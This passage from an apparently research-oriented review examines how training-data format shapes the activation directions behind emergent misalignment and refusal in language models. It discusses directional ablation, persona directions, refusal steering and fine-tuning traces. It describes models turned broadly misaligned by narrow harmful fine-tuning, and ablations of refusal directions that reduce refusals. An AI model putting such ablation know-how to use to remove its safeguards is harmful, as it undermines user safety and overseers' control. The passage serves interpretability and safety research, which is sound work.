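In the Olmo rows, the convergence appears again for medical advice but not for insecure code. But the two differ in both content and format, so these rows can't show which difference matters.

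The Qwen rows are more informative. Turning the aesthetic data into code lowered its similarity to medical advice from +0.80 to −0.12, even though the opinions stayed the same. Content also matters, because medical advice was much more similar to its own code version (+0.46) than to aesthetic code. The comparison between medical code and aesthetic code is missing. High similarity there would suggest that code-format training has its own common direction, while low similarity would suggest that the convergence is specific to conversational data.

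The cosine similarity of +0.46 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two directions are when only the random seed differs. Suppose the medical model and its code version had the same true direction, but each estimate also contained an error as long as the true part. If the errors were perpendicular to the true direction and to each other, the cosine similarity would be only 0.5. Estimates for the code version might be noisier because that model produced fewer misaligned answers. Noise is a less likely explanation for the aesthetic result, since random errors would tend to pull the similarity toward zero rather than make it negative at every layer.

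### Removing another model's direction

To test whether the difference affects behavior, Li and colleagues used directional ablation on the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice:

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48 |
| The medical model's own direction | 1.30 |
| The insecure-code model's direction | 15.28 |

Removing the model's own direction cut misalignment by 71 percent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction more than tripled it. If both models depended on the same direction, removing either one should have reduced misalignment.

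The increase is harder to explain than no effect would have been. The two directions are almost perpendicular, so removing one leaves more than 99 percent of the other's length, and something else in the medical model's activations must have changed. The ablation might have removed a component that suppressed misalignment, as OpenAI's assistant feature does, or it might have disturbed the model more generally. Removing random directions from the same layer would help distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers report no such control. They also don't report removing the medical direction from the insecure-code model.

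This test compared medical advice with the original insecure code, not with medical advice rewritten as code. It shows that the important direction can depend on the training data, but the evidence that format alone can change that direction comes from the cosine similarities.

These results also don't show that misalignment is more distributed after training on code, because each model could rely on a single direction that differs between the formats. Removing one direction from the medical advice model eliminated most of its misalignment, which suggests some concentration. Li and colleagues don't give the equivalent figure for the code model, and they didn't measure the stable rank of the activation changes in either model. The most useful addition would be to ablate each model's own direction, then its two or three strongest ones. If removing one direction were enough in the advice model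 but removing several were necessary in the code model, training on code would have distributed the behavior over more directions.

### Resemblance to the test questions

Li and colleagues explain the effect of format by how closely the training data resemble the test questions. For each test prompt, they took the original model's activation, a, and the average activation for the training prompts, μ, and calculated

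distance = 1 − cos(a, μ)

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, greater distance correlated with less misalignment after training (average rank correlation −0.73). There was almost no correlation before training (−0.07). The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and chose the best layer for each model.

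Advice prompts and the standard test questions are both open-ended. For the advice datasets, more open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, but insecure code showed no strong relation of this kind. Rewriting medical advice as code changes the prompts as well as the replies, so it may move the training data further from the test questions. The model might then be less misaligned on those questions without being less misaligned overall.

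Other studies support the idea that similar prompts change together. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models before and after narrow fine-tuning. The more a test prompt overlapped with the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly they tended to shift. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) found that even training on appropriate replies could cause misalignment in similar contexts. Models trained to recommend sharing or keeping research data gave similar recommendations about private user data in 12 to 31 percent of cases, up from at most 2.4 percent. They showed little misalignment on more distant questions. Rewording the test prompts reduced the effect but did not remove it.

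Misalignment can also depend on the reply format a prompt requests. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026), three models were trained on harmful medical advice enclosed in start and end tags, and every training prompt included a request for the tags. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2 to 22.8 percent of the time when a test question included this request, but at most 1 percent of the time when it didn't. The separation was weaker for financial advice, where models still gave misaligned answers 6 to 16 percent of the time without the request.

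Saxena measured only behavior. The instruction always came with the tagged reply in training, so the models may have responded to the instruction and not to the format of their own replies. Still, the result shows a risk in testing every model only with ordinary questions. A model trained on harmful code might be much more misaligned when the question asks for code. Researchers could check this by testing both the advice-trained and the code-trained versions with questions in both formats.

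### The case for a common persona

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. They compared models trained on insecure code with the same models prompted to act evil. Greater distance from the insecure-code data was associated with less misalignment in the trained models (average correlation −0.75) but not in the prompted ones (−0.08).

The average for the prompted models is misleading because it combines correlations of −0.66 in Olmo and +0.69 in Gemma with weaker ones in two Qwen models. In Olmo, the evil prompt produced about the same relation as fine-tuning did. The persona account also allows for a learned persona that is more active on some prompts than on others, perhaps those that resemble the training data.

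Nadaf found better evidence for a common persona by examining Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same replies under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the replies were identical, their wording could not explain the difference in activations. Nadaf extracted a set of four directions for each of four domains, including code. The average overlap between domains was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random sets. A set of directions common to all four domains captured 89 percent of the set for code.

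When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the persona directions to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 percent.

However, the ablation also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behavior, so it may have removed the model's ability to represent any reckless character. Removing the directions only after training eliminated just 36 percent of the misalignment. The study is also weaker evidence about misalignment learned from code. The removal test followed the recipe for advice-trained models, and in separate runs on insecure code, only 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned, no more than after training on the educational version.

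A common persona is still possible despite the low cosine similarities, because it could occupy several directions. Suppose one axis represents malice and another the kind of task, with advice positive and code negative. Advice training gives the direction (1, 1) and code training gives (1, −1). These directions have a cosine similarity of zero but contain the same amount of malice.

This example can also reproduce the ablation results. Suppose the advice-trained model has an activation of (0.2, 1), which is slightly malicious and strongly on the advice side. Removing the activation's part along (1, 1) leaves (−0.4, 0.4), so malice falls from 0.2 to −0.4. Removing its part along (1, −1) instead leaves (0.6, 0.6), so malice rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Removing one model's direction can therefore make another model more malicious even if both represent malice the same way. The numbers are invented,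 so they aren't evidence that Olmo works this way.

Some differences between datasets may have little to do with format. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5 32B on six datasets and asked each resulting model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. Models trained on medical, financial or sports advice nearly always chose the misaligned AI. Models trained on insecure code, legal advice or security advice always chose the aligned one, although they also gave many harmful answers. This split matches the source of the data, since the first three datasets came from one research group and the others came from elsewhere. It does not match the output format, since the legal and security advice models answered like the insecure code model.

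### Documents and instruction-response pairs

Another comparison changed the kind of reply while keeping the subject matter roughly the same. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most activated misaligned persona features in several open models. The documents they found were often about villains, domination or manipulation. They used these documents to build two kinds of training data. For the first, a language model cleaned up each human-written document while keeping its content and tone, and the result became the reply to a matching prompt. For the second, a language model wrote a new prompt and reply inspired by the document.

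At the highest learning rate, with 1,000 examples, the results for two Gemma models were:

| Training replies | Gemma 2 9B, misaligned (%) | Gemma 2 9B, incoherent (%) | Gemma 3 27B, misaligned (%) | Gemma 3 27B, incoherent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents | 2.3 | 73.3 | 4.6 | 32.1 |
| New model-written replies | 6.3 | 16.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

The human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment in any model, but the new instruction-response pairs did. Pairs inspired by documents for one Gemma model also caused misalignment in the other. Subject matter contributed too, because pairs inspired by random documents led to misalignment rates of only 3.8 percent in Gemma 2 and 4.0 percent in Gemma 3.

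Incoherent answers explain part of the difference, because they cannot count as misaligned. Among coherent answers, the misalignment rate for Gemma 2 was about 8.6 percent after training on documents and 7.5 percent after training on the new pairs. For Gemma 3, the rate was still higher after training on the new pairs, at 11.5 percent compared with 6.7 percent for documents. So the documents may have made Gemma 2 worse at answering questions without making its coherent answers any safer.

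The comparison also doesn't isolate the instruction-response format, because the documents had matching prompts too. The replies differed in whether they read like answers, who wrote them, and some of their content. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the format or the phrasing of model-written text was responsible.

Training on human-written answers can also cause broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Because the training data consisted of answers to questions, the result gives some support to the idea that the form of a reply matters more than whether a language model wrote it. But the upvoted answers also caused misalignment, which suggests that some of the effect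 came from fine-tuning on this kind of text and not from a malicious persona. Wang and colleagues likewise found broad misalignment after training on human data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

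## Does a direction encode the behavior or its wording?

Training on advice and training on code may produce different misalignment directions because advice and code are different kinds of text. Similar doubts apply to the other comparisons of format. A difference-in-means direction contains everything that separates two sets of examples on average, so if all of a model's refusals have the same style, the direction includes that style as well as the refusal. If the style varies, less of it remains in the average, and refusal can look more distributed even though the model represents it the same way.

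Suppose refusal is a part of length 1 along one axis, and the style of each refusal adds a part of length 2 along another. One model always refuses in style A and another always in style B:

model A: (1, 2, 0)

model B: (1, 0, 2)

The first number represents refusal and the other two represent the styles. The cosine similarity between these directions is only 0.2, although both models represent refusal identically.

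A model that uses several refusal styles equally often can also have a higher stable rank across its refusals, as varied topics can cause, even if ablating the average direction still removes the refusal part completely. But wording could also affect ablation. If a model refuses largely because its reply began with "I'm sorry", ablating a direction that promotes this opening would stop the refusal. A model with varied openings would have no single equivalent direction to remove. The training format would then have changed how the model produces a refusal, but not necessarily how many directions its decision to refuse occupies.

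Researchers who build steering directions have described the same problem. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, answer format and task framing among the differences a direction can capture by accident. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which studies how models that read images handle ambiguous questions, raises this concern about directions computed from open-ended replies. The problem can arise even with single-word answers. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that if a model's mistakes fall mostly in one class, subtracting its failures from its successes gives a direction that mainly encodes a preference for one label.

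### Eleven kinds of refusal

Faaiz Joad and four colleagues computed 11 refusal directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. These directions are a useful test case because the kinds of refusal differ in both reason and style. Some refusals respond to harmful requests, and others to requests that leave out necessary information, ask for something the model can't do, or treat it as a person. The directions differ by more than noise. Directions computed from different prompts of the same kind had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. Between kinds, similarity ranged from 0.92 (hate speech and help with crimes) to −0.06 (incomplete requests and harmless requests that sound harmful).

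Yet steering along any of these directions had a similar effect. As the steering got stronger, Gemma-2 9B refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones:

| Direction computed from | Harmful and harmless requests refused, weaker steering (%) | Harmful and harmless requests refused, stronger steering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 92 and 38 | 98 and 88 |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 95 and 38 | 100 and 97 |
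| General harmful requests | 97 and 59 | 100 and 100 |
| Help with crimes | 98 and 66 | 100 and 100 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 98 and 82 | 100 and 100 |

Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob for refusal. The description fits best at high strength, where the model refuses almost everything and the directions have little room to differ. With weaker steering, the share of harmless requests refused ranged from 38 to 82 percent, so the trade-off was not the same for every direction. (The paper gives an unsteered rate of 50 percent for both kinds of request, which does not fit the lower figures in the table, so the test prompts may have differed.)

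The models' stated reasons for refusing differed more clearly between directions. The researchers steered each model on 25 harmful requests and had another language model classify the refusals. Steering Gemma with the direction for requests that treat it as a person made it cite its lack of abilities every time. With the direction for incomplete requests, it cited missing information 76 percent of the time. The pattern was weaker in other models. In Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced ordinary safety refusals.

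Joad and colleagues tried to explain why such different directions have similar effects. For each kind of refusal, they ranked sparse autoencoder features by how much more often each feature was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At layer 20 of Gemma, 893 features were among the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds. The researchers call these a shared core and describe the rest as specific to a style or subject, such as short statements of confusion or legal disclaimers.

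The core is probably smaller than this count suggests. Khindkar and Povarova used a layer 20 autoencoder for the same model and report that only about 91 of its roughly 16,000 features are active at a time. A list of 1,000 may include many features that are almost never active on either set of prompts. These same features could fill the end of every list. Joad and colleagues also compared most kinds of refusal with the same harmless prompts, which makes the lists more alike.

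Ablation gives separate evidence that different kinds of refusal share a common part. In Gemma, ablating the direction for any one kind stopped at most 14 percent of refusals across a mixed test set, while ablating a direction averaged over all 11 kinds stopped 46 percent on average. The invented models above show how a single kind's direction could stop so few. Ablating model A's direction from model B's refusals leaves 80 percent of the refusal part, even though both models use the same axis for it. Averaging over many styles weakens each style's contribution and brings the direction closer to what the refusals have in common.

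The prompts for the 11 kinds also differed in subject, so the directions might partly represent topics. Each kind covered many topics, which makes this less likely to explain everything. For a more direct test, the researchers rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, then steered Gemma on 50 harmful requests with the new direction:

| How the researchers rewrote the prompts | Refusals that gave the intended reason, unsteered | Refusals that gave the intended reason, steered |
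|---|---|---|
| Harmful request → beyond the model's abilities | 6 | 26 |
| Harmful request → missing information | 14 | 11 |
| Harmful request → unsupported type of media | 6 | 5 |
| Missing information → harmful request | 26 | 33 |
| Beyond the model's abilities → harmful request | 26 | 31 |
| Unsupported type of media → harmful request | 26 | 30 |

Only the first change is large. The researchers conclude that the directions mainly represent the reason for refusing, but this is stronger than the table supports. They also used no steering as the baseline, when steering with the direction from the original prompts would have been a better one.

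### Changing the wording of a refusal

Khindkar and Povarova changed the wording of a model's refusals while keeping the decision to refuse nearly fixed. Gemma-2 9B normally declines questions about its own instructions, often by describing itself as a language model. They added the difference between its activations on harmful and ordinary prompts at layer 20, then counted words and phrases associated with danger, illegality and refusal. The rate of these terms rose from 2.55 per 100 tokens to 7.11 at moderate strength and 10.37 at the highest. Random directions of the same size gave rates between 1.13 and 2.16.

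Gemma still refused more than 80 percent of the time. When the user asked for its safety guidelines, for instance, the unsteered model introduced itself, while the steered model said it could not provide information that might harm others. So a direction that separates harmful from ordinary prompts can change how a model refuses without changing whether it refuses. The test used only ten prompts, and the list of phrases included "I cannot provide", so part of the increase comes from stock refusal language. Steering the opposite way, from harmful requests toward talk about being a language model, had a much smaller effect. The rate of such phrases rose from 0.21 to 2.75.

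The ablation experiment shows how wording can distort a measurement of refusal. Refusals of questions about the model fell from 100 to 35 percent according to a classifier that matched short word sequences. A language model that classified the replies by meaning labeled 40 percent as formal refusals, another 50 percent as deflections, and only 10 percent as neither. Most of the apparent loss of refusal was therefore a shift to softer wording.

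### Why several directions need not mean several mechanisms

If the direction for each kind of refusal is the sum of a common part and a style part of equal length, and the style parts are perpendicular, every pair of directions has a cosine similarity of 0.5, close to the typical values Joad and colleagues found. Steering along any of these directions would still add the same common part.

Perpendicular directions can belong to one mechanism. Suppose a later component triggers a refusal when the sum of the first two numbers in an activation exceeds 1. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but adding either one raises that sum by the same amount. Geometry alone can't show that two directions share a mechanism, so researchers have to change the activation along one direction and check whether the other still has its usual effect.

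Khindkar and Povarova argue that Gemma has two separate mechanisms because the two sets of features matter at different depths. They measured compliance on a scale from 0 to 5. Removing the features for harmful requests raised compliance with those requests by 0.05 at layer 9 and by 0.85 at layer 20. Removing the features for questions about the model had its largest effect (0.35) at layer 9. But at layer 31, removing the features for harmful requests also raised compliance with questions about the model, by 0.65. Two early detectors that feed the same late stage would also produce this pattern.

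### Copying the style of a disposition

Training can also teach a model the wording of a behavior without the behavior itself. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) used example replies from larger models to try to train models with about 0.6 to 2.3 billion parameters to check their work and admit uncertainty. Qwen3 0.6B seemed to improve by 15.3 percentage points on a coding test that cut replies off at 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the trained model scored 28.0 percent and the original scored 36.0 percent.

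The trained model learned to write phrases such as "let me reconsider", but after being told that its answer was wrong, it recovered in only 7.5 percent of cases, compared with 10.5 percent for the original model. The format of the examples had an even clearer effect on a larger Qwen model, for which about 89 percent of the training replies were essays with headings and similar formatting. That model began to answer coding questions with essays about code. Sadasivan suggests that the style was easy to learn because it was the same in every example, while the content varied.

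In a separate experiment without distillation, Sadasivan trained a probe on Gemma 4 E2B's activations at the last token of each of 100 answers to cooking questions, to predict which answers were correct. Its AUROC was 0.683 in cross-validation but fell to 0.516, almost chance, on 193 new prompts. The model sounded confident in 91.4 percent of its correct answers and 90.5 percent of its wrong ones, so its tone didn't help identify correct answers either.

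Sadasivan concludes that the final activation represents the end of a confident answer, not whether the answer is true. The claim that it represents the end of an answer is a guess, because no experiment tested for such a signal. The claim that it doesn't represent truth has better support, though 100 examples are few for a probe, and the new prompts were harder (the model answered 28.5 percent correctly, down from 58 percent). The probed model also had not been through the distillation, so the result can't show where training stored the new style.

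### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on uniform data can leave a mark even when the model reads something unrelated. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned harmful advice that causes emergent misalignment, six played a game about a secret word, and one had acquired a fondness for cats from lists of numbers. The researchers ran each pair of models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. For each of the first five token positions, they computed

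δ = mean(fine-tuned activation − original activation)

at the middle layer. They then converted δ into the tokens it most promotes. Between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data at the most informative position.

Adding δ while the fine-tuned model wrote a reply reproduced both the topic and the style of its training data. With δ added, a model trained on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by promoting high-growth stocks. A model trained on documents about baking produced something like the title of a baking manual.

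The researchers also gave this information to an AI agent that had to work out what each model had learned. With five chances to question the models, the agent identified the general subject or purpose of the training for 91 percent of them. The best agent without the activation differences managed 39 percent, even with 50 chances. On specific details, the agent with the activation differences scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30 percent of the models, compared with 1 percent for the agent without them.

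Minder and colleagues suspect that this is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

x′ = x_fine-tuned − (δ̂ · x_fine-tuned) δ̂ + (δ̂ · x_original) δ̂

where δ̂ is δ scaled to length one. This made all three tested models worse at predicting their training data. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting account implies. In the third, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than that of control directions.

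Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces, considerably so even at one unrelated example for every ten training examples. With equal amounts, the agent's average score never rose above 2. With twice as much unrelated text, steering along δ made the output hardly any more similar to the training data than it was without steering. The mixing had a drawback, especially in Llama-3.2 1B, which learned the intended false facts less well. Broad chat training, by contrast, left little or no detectable trace.

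These results matter most for studies that compare a model before and after training, because a direction from such a comparison could represent the subject and format of the training data as much as the behavior. Comparing harmful and harmless prompts within one model is safer, because any trace of the training data that is constant across prompts appears in both averages and cancels, though a trace that is stronger on harmful prompts would remain. The extended-refusal models were also trained on about 1.3 ordinary instructions for every refusal, which should have limited this kind of overfitting.

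### The same behavior from seven prompt formats

A low cosine similarity between directions from different formats does not necessarily show that the formats produced different representations. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed seven steering directions for each of 36 behaviors in Llama-2 7B, all from the same unchanged model. The prompts differed in whether they already contained the answer, included an instruction, or included five examples.

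Directions for the same behavior had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on which formats Braun compared. Sampling error explains little of this variation, since directions from two large samples in the same format had similarities above 0.99. One likely cause is that Braun took activations at different token positions. When the prompt already contained the answer, the activation came from the answer itself, where the model predicts what follows. Otherwise, it came from just before the answer.

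Despite these differences, all seven formats were about equally effective on average, and behaviors that were easy to steer with one direction tended to be easy to steer with the others. So the cosine similarity of −0.12 between the misalignment directions from medical advice and aesthetic code doesn't by itself show that the models represent misalignment differently. Steering was less consistent on individual questions, though. It had the opposite of the intended effect on 29 to 43 percent of them, depending on the prompt format, and some pairs of formats tended to succeed on different questions.

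Braun concludes that the reliability of steering depends mainly on how the model represents a behavior and less on the prompt. Steering worked best for behaviors where the pairs of examples differed in similar directions. However, all the tests used the same multiple-choice format, so the results don't show whether any of the directions would work in open conversation. The results also come from one model, and Braun notes that they are correlations.

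### Format effects without any training

Format can also spread information over token positions without changing a model's weights. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2 3B five examples of a simple task, such as writing a word in capitals, and then a new word. A classifier could identify the task perfectly from the activation at the last token of the examples. But replacing that activation with one from another task, at any of the 28 layers, never made the model switch tasks.

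Replacing activations at many positions together was more successful. At layer 8, replacing them at the outputs of all the examples made the model perform the other task in 94 percent of trials for the best-studied pair of tasks. Including the inputs raised this to 96 percent, while replacing only the inputs had no effect. This pair was unusual, and the average over all 56 pairs was 16.7 percent.

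Small changes in output format could prevent the switch. It failed completely between writing a word in capitals and writing it in capitals with a period, and between giving a word's length as "5" and as "five". Cheng and Zhang infer that the model stores an output template, distributed over the examples, rather than an abstract description of the task. But other small changes did not prevent the switch, which makes the results hard to fit into one rule. Adding a comma between two repeated words left the success rate at 90 percent, and changing the labels in a sentiment task from "positive" and "negative" to "good" and "bad" left it at 95 to 100 percent.

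Because nothing was trained, these templates exist only while the model reads the prompt. Researchers who find a behavior distributed over token positions therefore have to check whether the test prompt caused this, especially if the prompt contains example replies.

### Controls for a study of format

Besides matching the content across versions, a study of training format should combine each behavior with each format. That requires some helpful replies that look like refusals at first, such as "I'm sorry you're locked out. Here is how to reset your password." With two formats, let R₁ and R₂ be the average activations for refusals and C₁ and C₂ those for helpful replies. Then

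behavior direction = ½ [(R₁ − C₁) + (R₂ − C₂)]

format direction = ½ [(R₁ − R₂) + (C₁ − C₂)]

Any constant effect of format cancels out of the behavior direction. If the differences between refusals and helpful replies in the two formats, R₁ − C₁ and R₂ − C₂, still point in clearly different directions, the format affects refusals and helpful replies differently, and averaging the two hides this. The training data need the same balance. If a model's refusals and helpful answers all begin with "I'm sorry", the opening can't encode whether the model refuses.

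Researchers should also compute a direction in one format and test it in others, including at least one that no version was trained on. They should test it on new prompts too, since Sadasivan's probe collapsed on them. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* recommends a similar transfer test and suggests removing any part of a direction that lies along the vectors for the output labels.

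Comparing an intervention with random directions tests whether it does more than disturb the model. According to Minder and colleagues, matching the directions' length is not enough to make the comparison fair, because a random vector may lie mostly in dimensions the model hardly uses. They instead took the difference between the activations at two random positions in ordinary chat text, which gives a direction that the model's own activations vary along.

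A causal test is also necessary. Across 50 behaviors, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the size of the difference between activations explained only 0.2 percent of the variation in steering success. The test should score replies by their meaning rather than by stock phrases. On a difficult set of replies, Joad and colleagues found that phrase matching agreed with human labels 90.0 percent of the time, while a trained classifier agreed 96.3 percent of the time.

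With these controls in place, researchers could remove the format direction from each version and then measure how many directions refusal depends on. If the versions trained on varied replies still need more directions, then training on varied replies has spread refusal itself across more directions. If the difference disappears, the extra directions represented wording.
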